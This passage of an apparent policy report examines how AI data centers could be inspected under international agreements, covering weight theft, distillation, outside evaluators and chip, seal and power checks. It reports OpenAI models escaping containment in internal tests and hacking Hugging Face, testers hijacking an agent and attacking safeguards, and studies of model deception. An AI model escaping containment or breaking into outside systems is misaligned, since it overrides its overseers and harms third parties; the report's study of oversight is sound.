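A network connection could expose almost everything. Baker and colleagues discuss network taps, which intercept the data passing between chips so that someone can compare it with what the host has declared. In many large training runs, the chips constantly send one another parts of the model, so a tap that kept a full copy of this traffic could hold the model's weights. They therefore want both sides to vet and restrict these devices extensively.

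### Two terabytes and one sentence

The secrets differ enormously in size, and this affects how someone could steal them. In October 2026 the French company Mistral AI released a preview of a model called Mistral Large 4. Its documentation gives a total of 1.05 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights, according to Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas* (2026). If the computer stores each number in two bytes, a common format, the file takes up

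1.05 trillion × 2 bytes = 2.1 trillion bytes, or 2.1 terabytes.

No visitor could memorize the model's numbers or write them down, since copying one number per second would take about 33,000 years. But a pocket-sized portable drive can hold four terabytes, and copying the whole model onto it at one gigabyte per second would take 35 minutes.

A thief could take a smaller copy of the model. The files Mistral published use about one byte per number and take up just over a terabyte, and Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026) reports a more compact version of about 610 gigabytes. Volunteers have compressed the model to about 298 gigabytes, or a little over two bits per number. Such heavy compression usually makes a model less accurate, but a thief could copy this version onto the same drive in five minutes.

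Mistral put the weights of Mistral Large 4 online for anyone to download on 29 October, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. The model is useful here because developers of closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service, seldom publish their parameter counts.

An algorithmic secret can be short enough to memorize. Mistral Large 4, for example, contains 128 specialized sub-networks, called experts, but uses only four of them, plus one that is always on, for each step of its work. As a result, only about 52 billion of its parameters, a twentieth of the total, are active at a time, which saves a great deal of computing. Every developer knows this idea, called a mixture of experts, and it takes one sentence to explain. An unpublished idea of similar value could be just as short, and an inspector could memorize it and leave with nothing that a search at the exit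 would find.

A single sentence saves a rival from paying to find out which of many plausible ideas works. For a company that runs thousands of experiments to find a few improvements, this may be most of the cost. The rival still has to write the code, tune it and pay for the training run.

Stolen military designs have usually taken longer to exploit. The Soviet Union captured parts of the German V-2 missile in 1945, along with some of the people who had built it, but did not successfully launch its own copy until October 1948. It first had to produce the alloys, set up factories and train workers. Someone who stole a drawing from the plant at Votkinsk would have had to do similar work.

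Someone who copies model weights has the finished product. Spider's Web reports that a team at Hugging Face, the website where Mistral published its files, ran Mistral Large 4 on one Apple desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory. The model produced about 15 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) a second, which is fast enough for one user. Serving millions of people would still take many chips, so stolen weights do not make a poor country's AI industry equal to a rich one's.

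### Theft and copying in 2025 and 2026

An employee committed the best-documented theft of AI secrets. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had taken thousands of pages about the chips and software in Google's AI data centers while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. He pasted text from internal files into a note-taking program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI accused one of its own former engineers in court of copying confidential files before he left. Neither case is known to have involved the weights of a finished model. Ding's case concerned chip and network layout, which an inspector might see on a walk-through, though in much less detail.

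Copying on the largest scale needed no access to a building. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a more capable model and trains its own model on the answers. The technique is standard and often legitimate. In September 2026 the American agencies CISA, the NSA and the FBI warned that six Chinese companies had used it on an industrial scale against American models, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). The six were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

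According to the agencies, the companies hid their activity by sending requests through intermediaries that concealed the requests' country of origin and by spreading them across pools of paid accounts. By mid-2026, Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from two leading American models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to teach its own models to reason step by step.

The agencies work for a government that is competing with China over AI, and it is unclear how much the copying achieved. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* points out that nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of its Kimi model's advanced ability comes from distillation and how much from its engineers' ingenuity.

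Distillation also moves much less data than copying weights. A token of English text is about four characters long, so five billion tokens take up about 20 gigabytes, a hundredth of the size of Mistral Large 4 at two bytes per weight. A company that watches its network for two-terabyte transfers would miss a 20-gigabyte one.

A model's answers are more useful for distillation if they come with its reasoning, the intermediate working that leading developers usually hide from users. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the security firm Xint found a flaw in OpenAI's systems that let researchers move this reasoning from one model to another, which could have made distillation cheaper. Researchers demonstrated the flaw, which is not evidence that a rival used it. But the demonstration shows that information can escape through a feature that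 its designers never meant to carry secrets, and a connection installed for inspectors would be one more place to look for such flaws.

Developers have tightened their security against the theft of model weights, but they claim only limited protection. In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, proposed five levels of security for weights, ranging from one that would stop amateurs to one that would withstand the most capable states even if they made the theft a top priority. RAND thought reaching the highest level would take new research and help from governments. When Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, brought in a stricter standard in May 2025, it said the standard should stop most criminal and commercial thieves. It did not claim the standard would stop an insider with privileged access to the systems that handle the weights, or a state that targeted the company specifically.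 Inspectors from a rival power would come from such a state and would have permission to enter.

One of Anthropic's measures limits how fast data can leave the machines that store the weights, so that files this large take a long time to copy. If the limit were a million bits per second, copying 2.1 terabytes would take 194 days, long enough for someone to notice, but copying 298 gigabytes would take only 28. An inspector who plugged in a drive, or a monitoring device with its own outside connection, would bypass the limit.

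Controls on what leaves a site can also fail when no visitor is involved. Transformer reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of containment during internal tests and hacked into Hugging Face's systems.

### Why inspection may cost less than it seems

If American companies are already losing secrets through employees and distillation, inspection should be judged by how much it would add to those losses. Ding worked at Google for years and knew which files to open, while an inspector would have a few days, an escort and a list of permitted questions. A government that wants a rival's algorithms might reasonably prefer recruiting an engineer to sending an inspector.

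This argument is stronger for training code and algorithmic secrets than for weights. Companies let researchers read code because researchers need it to do their jobs, but companies can keep the weights from nearly all of them. There is no public evidence that spies routinely obtain the weights of leading closed models, so if inspection created a new way to obtain them, the added loss could be large.

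A more promising argument is that many rules would concern quantities. An agreement might limit how many chips a country has or how much computing goes into one training run, and an inspector can count chips without reading a model. Scher and Thiergart describe a check in which a data center keeps a register of its work and shows that it had too little computing left over for a forbidden run. For example, a site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors confirm that permitted jobs used 6.9 million of these, 300,000 remain, so a forbidden run that needs a million cannot have taken place there that month.

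The 6.9 million would be hard to confirm, because a host could list a forbidden run as a weather forecast. To check for this, Scher and Thiergart suggest rerunning some of the declared jobs in a data center that both sides trust, which would require someone to hand over the code and data. They think inspectors would find it hard to distinguish jobs using outside measurements such as power use, but easier with temporary access to the code. They also propose one arrangement that requires no code, a physical limit on how fast groups of chips can exchange data with the outside. This would allow a model to answer users but make a large training run shared across groups inefficient.

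Rules that limit quantities also become less effective as methods improve. If a company learns to train the same model with a tenth of the computing, a limit that once prevented dangerous models will permit them. Inspectors could count the computing used correctly every month and never notice the change. The other side could adjust the limit only if it knew about the improvement, which is an algorithmic secret.

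The number of sites inspected also affects what inspectors could learn. Mistral says it trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia chips in its own European data centers. Scher and Thiergart use 5,000 chips as an example of a small-to-medium amount of computing, and warn that several sites of that size could together carry out a large training run in secret. Inspecting only the largest data centers would miss such sites, but including smaller ones would send inspectors to many more places, each with its own secrets.

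Some useful rules don't concern quantities, so an inspector could not check them by counting chips alone. For example, governments may want to know whether a developer tested a model's ability to help make weapons of mass destruction before releasing it. Baker and colleagues explain that checking this requires identifying which models, data and code the developer used and then running tests on them.

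### How long a secret lasts

AI secrets also lose their value quickly, whereas a missile design can stay useful for decades. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (May 2026), the research institute Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap was eight points on Epoch AI's index of general capability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If this lag is typical, a model as capable as a leading one stolen today will be free to download by early next year.

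Other measurements give a longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities, as of October 2026. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a lag of four to seven months in the same field, down from six to ten. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones, whose questions developers cannot prepare for. It concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though its data are thin. That correction would make Epoch's general figure closer to eight months. Companies also use their newest models internally before releasing them, so a thief inside the company might gain a longer lead than comparisons of released models suggest.

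The lag is probably short partly because of copying. If Chinese developers owe some of their progress to distillation, as the American agencies say, the four-month lag reflects how fast secrets leak as well as how fast they become obsolete. A developer that stopped the leak might keep its lead for longer, which weakens the argument that there is little left to protect.

An agreement could also keep secrets valuable for longer. A model is normally out of date after a few months because developers keep producing better ones. If the two leading powers agreed to pause development, as in Gan's model, and kept to it, the best model on the day of the pause would still be the best a year later, and its weights would hold their value for as long as the agreement lasted. Secrets would therefore lose value most slowly under the kind of agreement that needs the strictest inspection.

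The estimates apply only to models, and other secrets can stay sensitive for longer. A hospital's patient records are as sensitive after four months as on the first day. The location of an electrical transformer stays useful to a saboteur until the owner rebuilds the site.

### A lead of a few months

Four months may be a long time if AI speeds up its own development. AISI describes the gap between open and closed models as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before the same abilities spread without safeguards. It reports that two closed models released in April 2026 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen since testing began. A theft just after such a jump would remove most of the preparation time, and nobody can recall weights once they are public.

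Transformer similarly argues that a temporary advantage in chips could become a lasting one if automated research assistants help improve their successors. OpenAI planned to run such an assistant with about eight times as much effective computing as DeepSeek has in total.

In a simplified example, two rivals progress at the same speed, with one four months ahead. AI doubles the speed of research once it reaches a certain level of ability. The leader reaches this level first and does eight months' worth of ordinary work in the four months before the follower gets there. The gap has doubled, although neither side has become cleverer or bought more chips. If the follower steals the leader's model just before the leader reaches that level, there is no gap.

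Whether AI will speed up research so sharply is disputed, and Transformer's argument is explicitly conditional. But a government could refuse inspectors simply because it thinks the next few months might be decisive.

### Who loses more

In a mutual inspection, the two sides may reveal very different things even though each opens the same kind of building. The leader in AI would show its rival methods that the rival lacks, and would mostly see methods it had already tried. In Coe and Vaynman's model, too great a loss on one side is enough to prevent a deal.

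The imbalance is greatest for weights, which several Chinese developers publish. Epoch's data list Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Z.AI's GLM-5 as open to unrestricted download, while the leading American models are available only through their developers' services. An American inspector who copied Kimi K2.6 in Beijing would have a file that was already on the internet, while a Chinese inspector who copied GPT-5.5 would have one of OpenAI's most valuable possessions. But some Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max, are closed too.

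The follower has other things to hide, such as a shortage of chips. In remarks to investors that leaked in July 2026, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said he needed 200,000 of Huawei's newest chips to train a leading model and could get 16,000. Transformer, which reported the remarks, took them as support for American export controls. An inspector who counted the chips at DeepSeek's data centers would confirm such a shortage and show Washington how well its controls were working.

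Inspectors might also learn where the chips came from. According to the White House official Michael Kratsios, Moonshot trained Kimi on advanced Nvidia chips that it had either smuggled into China or used remotely in Thailand. An inspector could recognize smuggled chips in a Chinese data center by their labels. A check of training data could turn up millions of answers from American models. Disclosing even chip counts and data lists could cut off the follower's supply of chips or bring sanctions on its companies.

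So the leader probably loses more from any access that reaches weights and algorithms, while the follower may lose more from a chip count. The leader therefore has a reason to prefer agreements limited to quantities, such as the number of chips, which the follower has a reason to oppose.

### Other people's secrets

A developer can agree to expose its own secrets, but many data centers hold other organizations' secrets. Large cloud companies rent chips in the same building to banks, hospitals, drug makers and government agencies. These customers have not signed an arms control agreement, and many would not know that an inspector had come.

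Some customers already see the cloud company's own access to their data as a risk. Spider's Web expects organizations with confidential data to be among the main users of Mistral Large 4, because they can run it on their own machines and keep their documents, source code and financial records away from an outside supplier. A customer that doesn't trust its supplier with this data is unlikely to accept a foreign inspector in the supplier's server room.

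*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) assumes as a precaution that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI on personal, corporate and state secrets, and that a future treaty might have to cover even those uses. An inspector who traced a suspicious computing job at a shared site could then find that it belonged to an intelligence agency. The host government would have to explain the job or leave the suspicion unresolved.

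Housing AI systems in separate buildings would help keep other organizations' work out of inspectors' view. Harack and colleagues list keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites among their best practices, and a company that trains models in its own data centers, as Mistral does, can admit inspectors without exposing another organization's work. Separation is harder where a cloud company moves jobs between machines from hour to hour to keep its chips busy. When inspectors arrive, a rack that trained a model the day before may be processing a hospital's scans.

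## Which outsiders do AI developers already admit, and on what terms?

AI developers already let some outsiders read internal documents, question staff and test unreleased models. The terms of this access are the best available evidence of how much exposure developers will tolerate. These outsiders come from the developer's own government, an allied government or an organization the developer chose, and none represents a rival state. Most accept limits on what they may publish.

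### Government testers

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AISI both test OpenAI's products under voluntary agreements. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites on a user's behalf. The flaws looked harmless until the testers combined them with a method of hijacking the agent. In about half of their attempts, the testers could then take control of the computer systems the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

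AISI received more. From May 2025 it tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI gave it:

- prototypes of the safeguards
- versions of the models without some of their guardrails
- the company's internal rules on biological misuse
- the reasoning of the models that monitor users for dangerous requests

OpenAI also switched off some defenses so that AISI could attack others separately. AISI sent back more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses.

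These advantages made the tests so productive, and OpenAI acknowledges that real attackers would not have them. OpenAI could hardly give a rival state the same advantages, because that state would learn how to defeat the safeguards. The company describes its partners as "allied governments". It can end the arrangement when it likes, and it did not say who decides what the two institutes may publish.

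### Private evaluators before the summer of 2026

Until recently, private evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before its release, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains. Apollo, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, argues that these tests come too late to catch a model that causes harm inside the company during development.

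Some outside evaluators have seen more than the finished model. OpenAI gave outside teams secure access to early versions of GPT-5. In 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, test internal models and read the models' reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence it could use in its public report, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

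METR has also reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. For the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"*, METR staff read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its report, along with a draft of an internal review. Anthropic answered more than two dozen of their questions. For an earlier review, METR interviewed key Anthropic employees.

### Six days at OpenAI

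OpenAI let three outsiders investigate after its models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Two were from METR and one was from Redwood Research, another nonprofit. They initially had two days on site and returned twice, for six days in all, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Because there was so much material, they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgment significantly worse than human researchers'. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

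These investigators had an invitation, and everyone already knew about the incident. A chemical weapons team on a challenge inspection has only a few days and may face a host that is hiding something. If inspectors at an AI developer also needed AI to get through the records in time, they would have to bring their own model or use the host's. The host might fear that the inspectors' model was copying secrets, and the inspectors might fear that the host's model was overlooking violations.

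The investigators also needed help from inside OpenAI. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that their technical contact there was Tomek Korbak, whom the company later fired along with two other employees who worked on safety. The three have since said they fear OpenAI is retreating from its promises about outside evaluators.

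### Evaluators with desks

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun with six people from METR. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The announced terms differ considerably:

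| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
| Access | Internal tools on a par with Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Code, data, training records and models relevant to agreed questions | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
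| What the developer may withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information, details of model architecture | Information it considers a security risk, intellectual property or technically infeasible to share | Anything beyond the agreed access |
| Publication | No veto; redactions only in narrow categories set in advance | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information | OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information; no results on internal-only models |

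Anthropic employees may talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, except about the excluded subjects. METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes this as the highest of three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval before they publish.

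Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners permanently inside the largest banks. The two are more alike in their daily work than in who has control. A bank cannot choose its regulator or send the examiners home, whereas Anthropic invited METR and no law requires it to let METR stay.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows the withheld information to evaluators, who publish their evidence and conclusions. These evaluators resemble the trusted third party in Coe and Vaynman's theory, except that Anthropic, the inspected side, chose them. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* notes that researchers had worried about leading laboratories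 influencing reviews by controlling access and publication.

OpenAI's terms leave more of that control with the company. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. The evaluators must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any other employee who approaches them. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the four organizations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees.

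Apollo also may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes this rule and concludes that the program is welcome but falls short of Altman's pledge. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* supports him, since Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Rules like these would remove most of the value of interviews in a treaty inspection, because an employee who knew of a violation would have to report it with the employer's knowledge, and the employer could decline to confirm it.

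The evaluators did get the right to report what they could not see. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI approved or declined and how this affected its conclusions. Its full findings will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear complaints about access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain its limits in public as essential. Readers who know that OpenAI refused a request can at least judge how much to trust a report that finds no problems.

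METR's work at OpenAI is narrower than its work at Anthropic. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. It can set its own priorities within that run, but Mother Jones reports that OpenAI described the scope as less expansive than METR had proposed.

Some evaluators also have business ties to the companies. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture for its evaluation, and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz compares its role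 to contract work. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers computing costs.

### From promises to legal duties

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presents its agreement with the four evaluators as part of keeping that promise, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. If the agreement does count, a company can honor the accord while choosing the evaluators, approving the questions and withholding some of the evidence.

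Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. An audit required by state law can be harder to cancel than a voluntary one, but a foreign government would not necessarily accept an auditor who satisfies Illinois.

The European Union can already compel access. Article 92 of its AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task, and the Commission has been able to enforce this power since 2 August 2026. It may evaluate a model when the company's written answers are not enough to establish compliance, or to investigate a serious risk across the EU. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to examine it. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act requires officials and experts to protect trade secrets.

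The Commission is a foreign authority with a legal right to examine an American developer's code. The developer has reason to comply because it wants to sell in Europe, much as American chemical firms accepted inspectors partly to protect their exports. A developer that does not offer its models in China has no such reason to admit Chinese officials.

In the United States, Senator Mark Warner has proposed the most intrusive access. According to *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), an analysis of his bills by the law firm King & Spalding, the Secure AI Act (S.5061) would require a developer to give the National Security Agency a model's weights, and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before release. The agency could offer guidance but could not block the release or order changes. A developer that withheld access could face a fine of at least $100,000 a day.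 By contrast, an executive order of June 2026 invites companies to submit models voluntarily for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release.

In July 2026 the firm thought the bill was unlikely to pass in its current form before the congressional session ended. Even if it passed, it would do little to reassure Beijing, because the weights would go to an American intelligence agency, and Beijing would have no reason to believe what that agency said about an American model.

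Warner's separate bill on data centers (S.5054) could reveal more to a rival. It would require sites with a power demand of 25 megawatts or more to report their electricity use, water use and backup generation, and federal agencies would publish the information every year. An inspector walking through a site could learn some of the same things, so a company would lose less by admitting one if they were already public. Publication would also let a saboteur get the information without a visit.

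### The US–China dialogue

The governments whose mutual inspection would matter most have begun to talk about AI. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington expected the two sides to meet in Shenzhen the following week and exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control of the technology. They had also agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) does not list inspection among his aims.

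None of these measures requires either country to admit the other's officials. An alert reveals only what the government sending it chooses to disclose, and a government can explain how it tests models without letting anyone see the results. Common tests could still help if the two governments ever agreed to check each other's models, because they would not have to argue first over what counts as a dangerous result.

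### Would the same terms work for a rival?

Developers have widened access quickly. In little more than a year, some evaluators went from testing models shortly before release to working at desks inside Anthropic. This suggests that a developer may change its mind about what it can safely show after a serious incident, and that staff can get used to outsiders' questions.

The IAEA lets states volunteer information beyond their legal duties. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) proposes that AI developers do something similar by publishing summaries of their computing use, test results and participation in outside audits. Developers already publish reports on the abilities and risks of new models, a practice that has spread since 2019 without an international body to enforce it. Krawec is less hopeful about mandatory inventories of data center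 hardware, because these would need a central body with the power to demand them.

A treaty could also borrow two procedures from the current arrangements, neither of which depends on the two sides being friends. Anthropic's list of excluded subjects resembles managed access, because both sides know before the visit what the host may conceal. The right to report a refusal resembles chemical weapons inspectors' duty to report how much access they received.

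How well secrets are protected does depend on the relationship between the inspector and the developer. Anthropic could sue METR over a leak because both work in the same country, and other developers would stop admitting METR. An inspector from a rival state would go home to a government that might want the secrets and could reward the inspector for stealing them. If AI inspectors had the immunity that Antarctic observers have, a developer could do little to one who memorized an algorithmic secret.

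Even a loyal evaluator can have information stolen. METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later searched METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but an organization that held several developers' secrets would attract a state that could not get into the laboratories themselves.

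Current evaluators look for dangers that a developer may have missed and often wants to know about, while treaty inspectors would look for violations that someone was trying to hide. In their announced programs, Anthropic and OpenAI do not ask evaluators to search for undeclared data centers or check whether a company has reported all its chips. Success in these programs would therefore be weak evidence that the same methods could catch a cheating government.

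The existing terms are useful mainly as a guide to what developers will refuse. Anthropic withholds details of model architecture even from METR, the evaluator it gives the most access to. It probably wouldn't volunteer those details to a Chinese inspector, so an agreement requiring them would need a government willing to overrule the company.

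## How much can a physical inspection establish without exposing models or code?

An inspector who checks only hardware does not need to know a model's architecture. The inspector could test four claims by a data center's owner: the site has the declared number of chips, they are the chips on the list, nobody has moved them since the last visit, and the building has no hidden halls. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable today, but notes that it is labor-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

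### Counting the chips

Inspectors need a declaration to compare their count with. Krawec suggests a confidential one modeled on the itemized lists of nuclear material that governments give the IAEA. The operator of a data center would list its AI chips and the ordinary processors, memory, storage, network equipment and cooling systems around them.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe how a visit could then proceed. They write about the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American limits on chip exports, but the steps would suit a treaty:

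1. Before the visit, the operator sends a list of serial numbers, a map showing which equipment is in which rack, the delivery records and the names of the people who will escort the inspectors.
2. On arrival, the inspectors check the escorts' identities against those names.
3. They count the chips and read the serial numbers on a random sample.
4. They compare the results with the numbers the operator has reported.

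The last step is only as reliable as the records. The bureau's own files show how many chips a customer has received over the years, which may differ from how many are at the site today.

A count shows how much computing power the site has, and the rack map shows part of its layout, but neither reveals anything about the models. The inspector also doesn't need to be an AI researcher. Andersson Sundén and colleagues worry about recruitment because international inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior AI engineers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An experienced data center technician could read labels and test equipment for much less than a senior AI engineer, and would be less likely to recognize an algorithmic secret on a whiteboard.

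Serial numbers are easy to forge, and Scher and Thiergart do not expect basic ones to withstand a determined state. In 2026 American prosecutors indicted three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, including an executive, for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald report that after the real servers had gone to China, the men allegedly set out non-working replicas for inspectors, with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection. A government could carry out this kind of deception better than smugglers could.

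Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check the labels for signs of tampering and confirm that the equipment works. A stronger check would verify each chip's identity using a secret key stored inside it. Some AI chips already have such keys, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing designs could stop a capable state from extracting them.

### When the computer is the object of inspection

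The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules on managed access let a host shroud its computers and log them off. This hides little that chemical inspectors need, because they have come to learn about the chemicals in the tanks. The same measures would obstruct inspectors at an AI data center, who need to examine the computers and confirm that they work. If the host covers the racks, the inspectors cannot count the chips, and if it switches the servers off, a real one looks much like a replica.

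The two sides could agree on a short test instead. The host would move its work off a server the inspectors chose, clear the memory and disconnect the network cable. It would then run a small program that both governments had examined beforehand. The program would make each chip identify itself and complete a standard calculation at full speed. The inspectors would learn that the chips were genuine without seeing the host's models or code. The host would lose some working time and would have to trust that clearing the memory had removed everything.

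Other protections used in chemical inspections transfer easily. The host can still cover control-room screens, labels with customers' names and papers on desks, because none of these helps inspectors count the chips.

Avellar and Grunewald also discuss a method that would keep inspectors out of the building most of the time. An inspector could ask the owner to send back a particular chip at short notice. An owner who had sold that chip to a smuggler months earlier would find this hard to do. A chip's working memory empties when it loses power, so the returned chip should not contain a model.

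The other method measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a trusted server. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometers of the server. This could show that a chip had not left for another continent, but not which building it was in. Someone who extracted the chip's key could also answer from a different machine nearby.

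### Seals, cameras and gates

A chip count covers only the day of the inspection. To show that nobody has moved the chips since, inspectors can leave seals behind. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) points to the seals that the IAEA puts on containers of nuclear material. Each seal has a unique identifier and shows damage if someone opens it, so an inspector who finds the right seal intact has good evidence that the contents are unchanged.

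Seals work well on containers that stay closed for months. At a data center, technicians must open servers to replace failed parts, and each repair would break a seal. The operator could save the broken seals and failed chips for the next inspection, or inspectors could live nearby, as American inspectors did at Votkinsk. Baker and colleagues write that engineers still have to design and manufacture tamper-proof enclosures for servers, among other equipment.

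Cameras can record what happens between visits. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors would probably install their own instead of relying on the operator's. The inspectors would point the cameras at the chips to see whether anyone removed, added or modified them. A camera aimed at a closed rack shows little about the model inside, but it shows who works there and how often equipment fails. The host would also worry that the camera contained a hidden microphone or radio. The host could ask to examine the cameras first and insist that the footage stay on site unless it showed a possible violation.

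A hundred cameras produce 2,400 hours of video a day, which takes a long time to watch. To look for violations, Scher and Thiergart suggest using an AI system that both sides trust, though they would also have to agree on which system that is.

Joint monitoring of the gates would add another check, with precedents in the INF Treaty and the first START treaty. At Votkinsk, missile stages left by railcar, and inspectors could ignore anything too small to contain one. Monitoring would be harder for AI chips because a person can carry one out in a backpack, so guards would have to search everyone who left. Chemical weapons inspectors, by contrast, may not search people at all. The host would probably accept the searches more readily if its own guards did them while inspectors watched, since it also wants to prevent theft.

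### The building and its power supply

A site could pass every check in the halls inspectors see while more chips ran behind a wall. To rule this out, inspectors can compare the building with its plans, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants. They would measure the outside walls and the rooms, add up the floor areas and ask the host to explain any missing space. They would also follow the power cables and cooling pipes, because a hidden hall would need power and cooling.

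These checks reveal nothing about models or code, but the site plans they rely on would be very useful to a saboteur. The host could reduce that risk by keeping the plans on site and forbidding copies, though inspectors would still remember which transformer supplied the whole building.

Inspectors can check for hidden chips more cheaply by comparing the electricity a site uses with what its declared chips should need. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips and the equipment around them need about six megawatts, or 1.2 kilowatts per chip. A site that declares 50,000 H100s should therefore draw about 60 megawatts when they are all busy. If the meters show 72, the extra 12 megawatts could power another 10,000 chips.

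The method has a wide margin of error. An uncertainty of 10 percent at this site would be six megawatts, enough to hide 5,000 chips. A normal reading proves little if some declared chips were idle, since hidden chips could have used the power the idle ones did not. Scher and Thiergart add that the comparison is difficult when a site mixes older and newer chips, or AI chips and other computers.

Detailed power readings can also reveal secrets. When Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model, thousands of chips started and paused together, and the site's power use instantly jumped or fell by tens of megawatts. Readings taken every second would let a rival see when a large training run began and how often it stopped. A monthly total would hide these details but still reveal a large undeclared hall.

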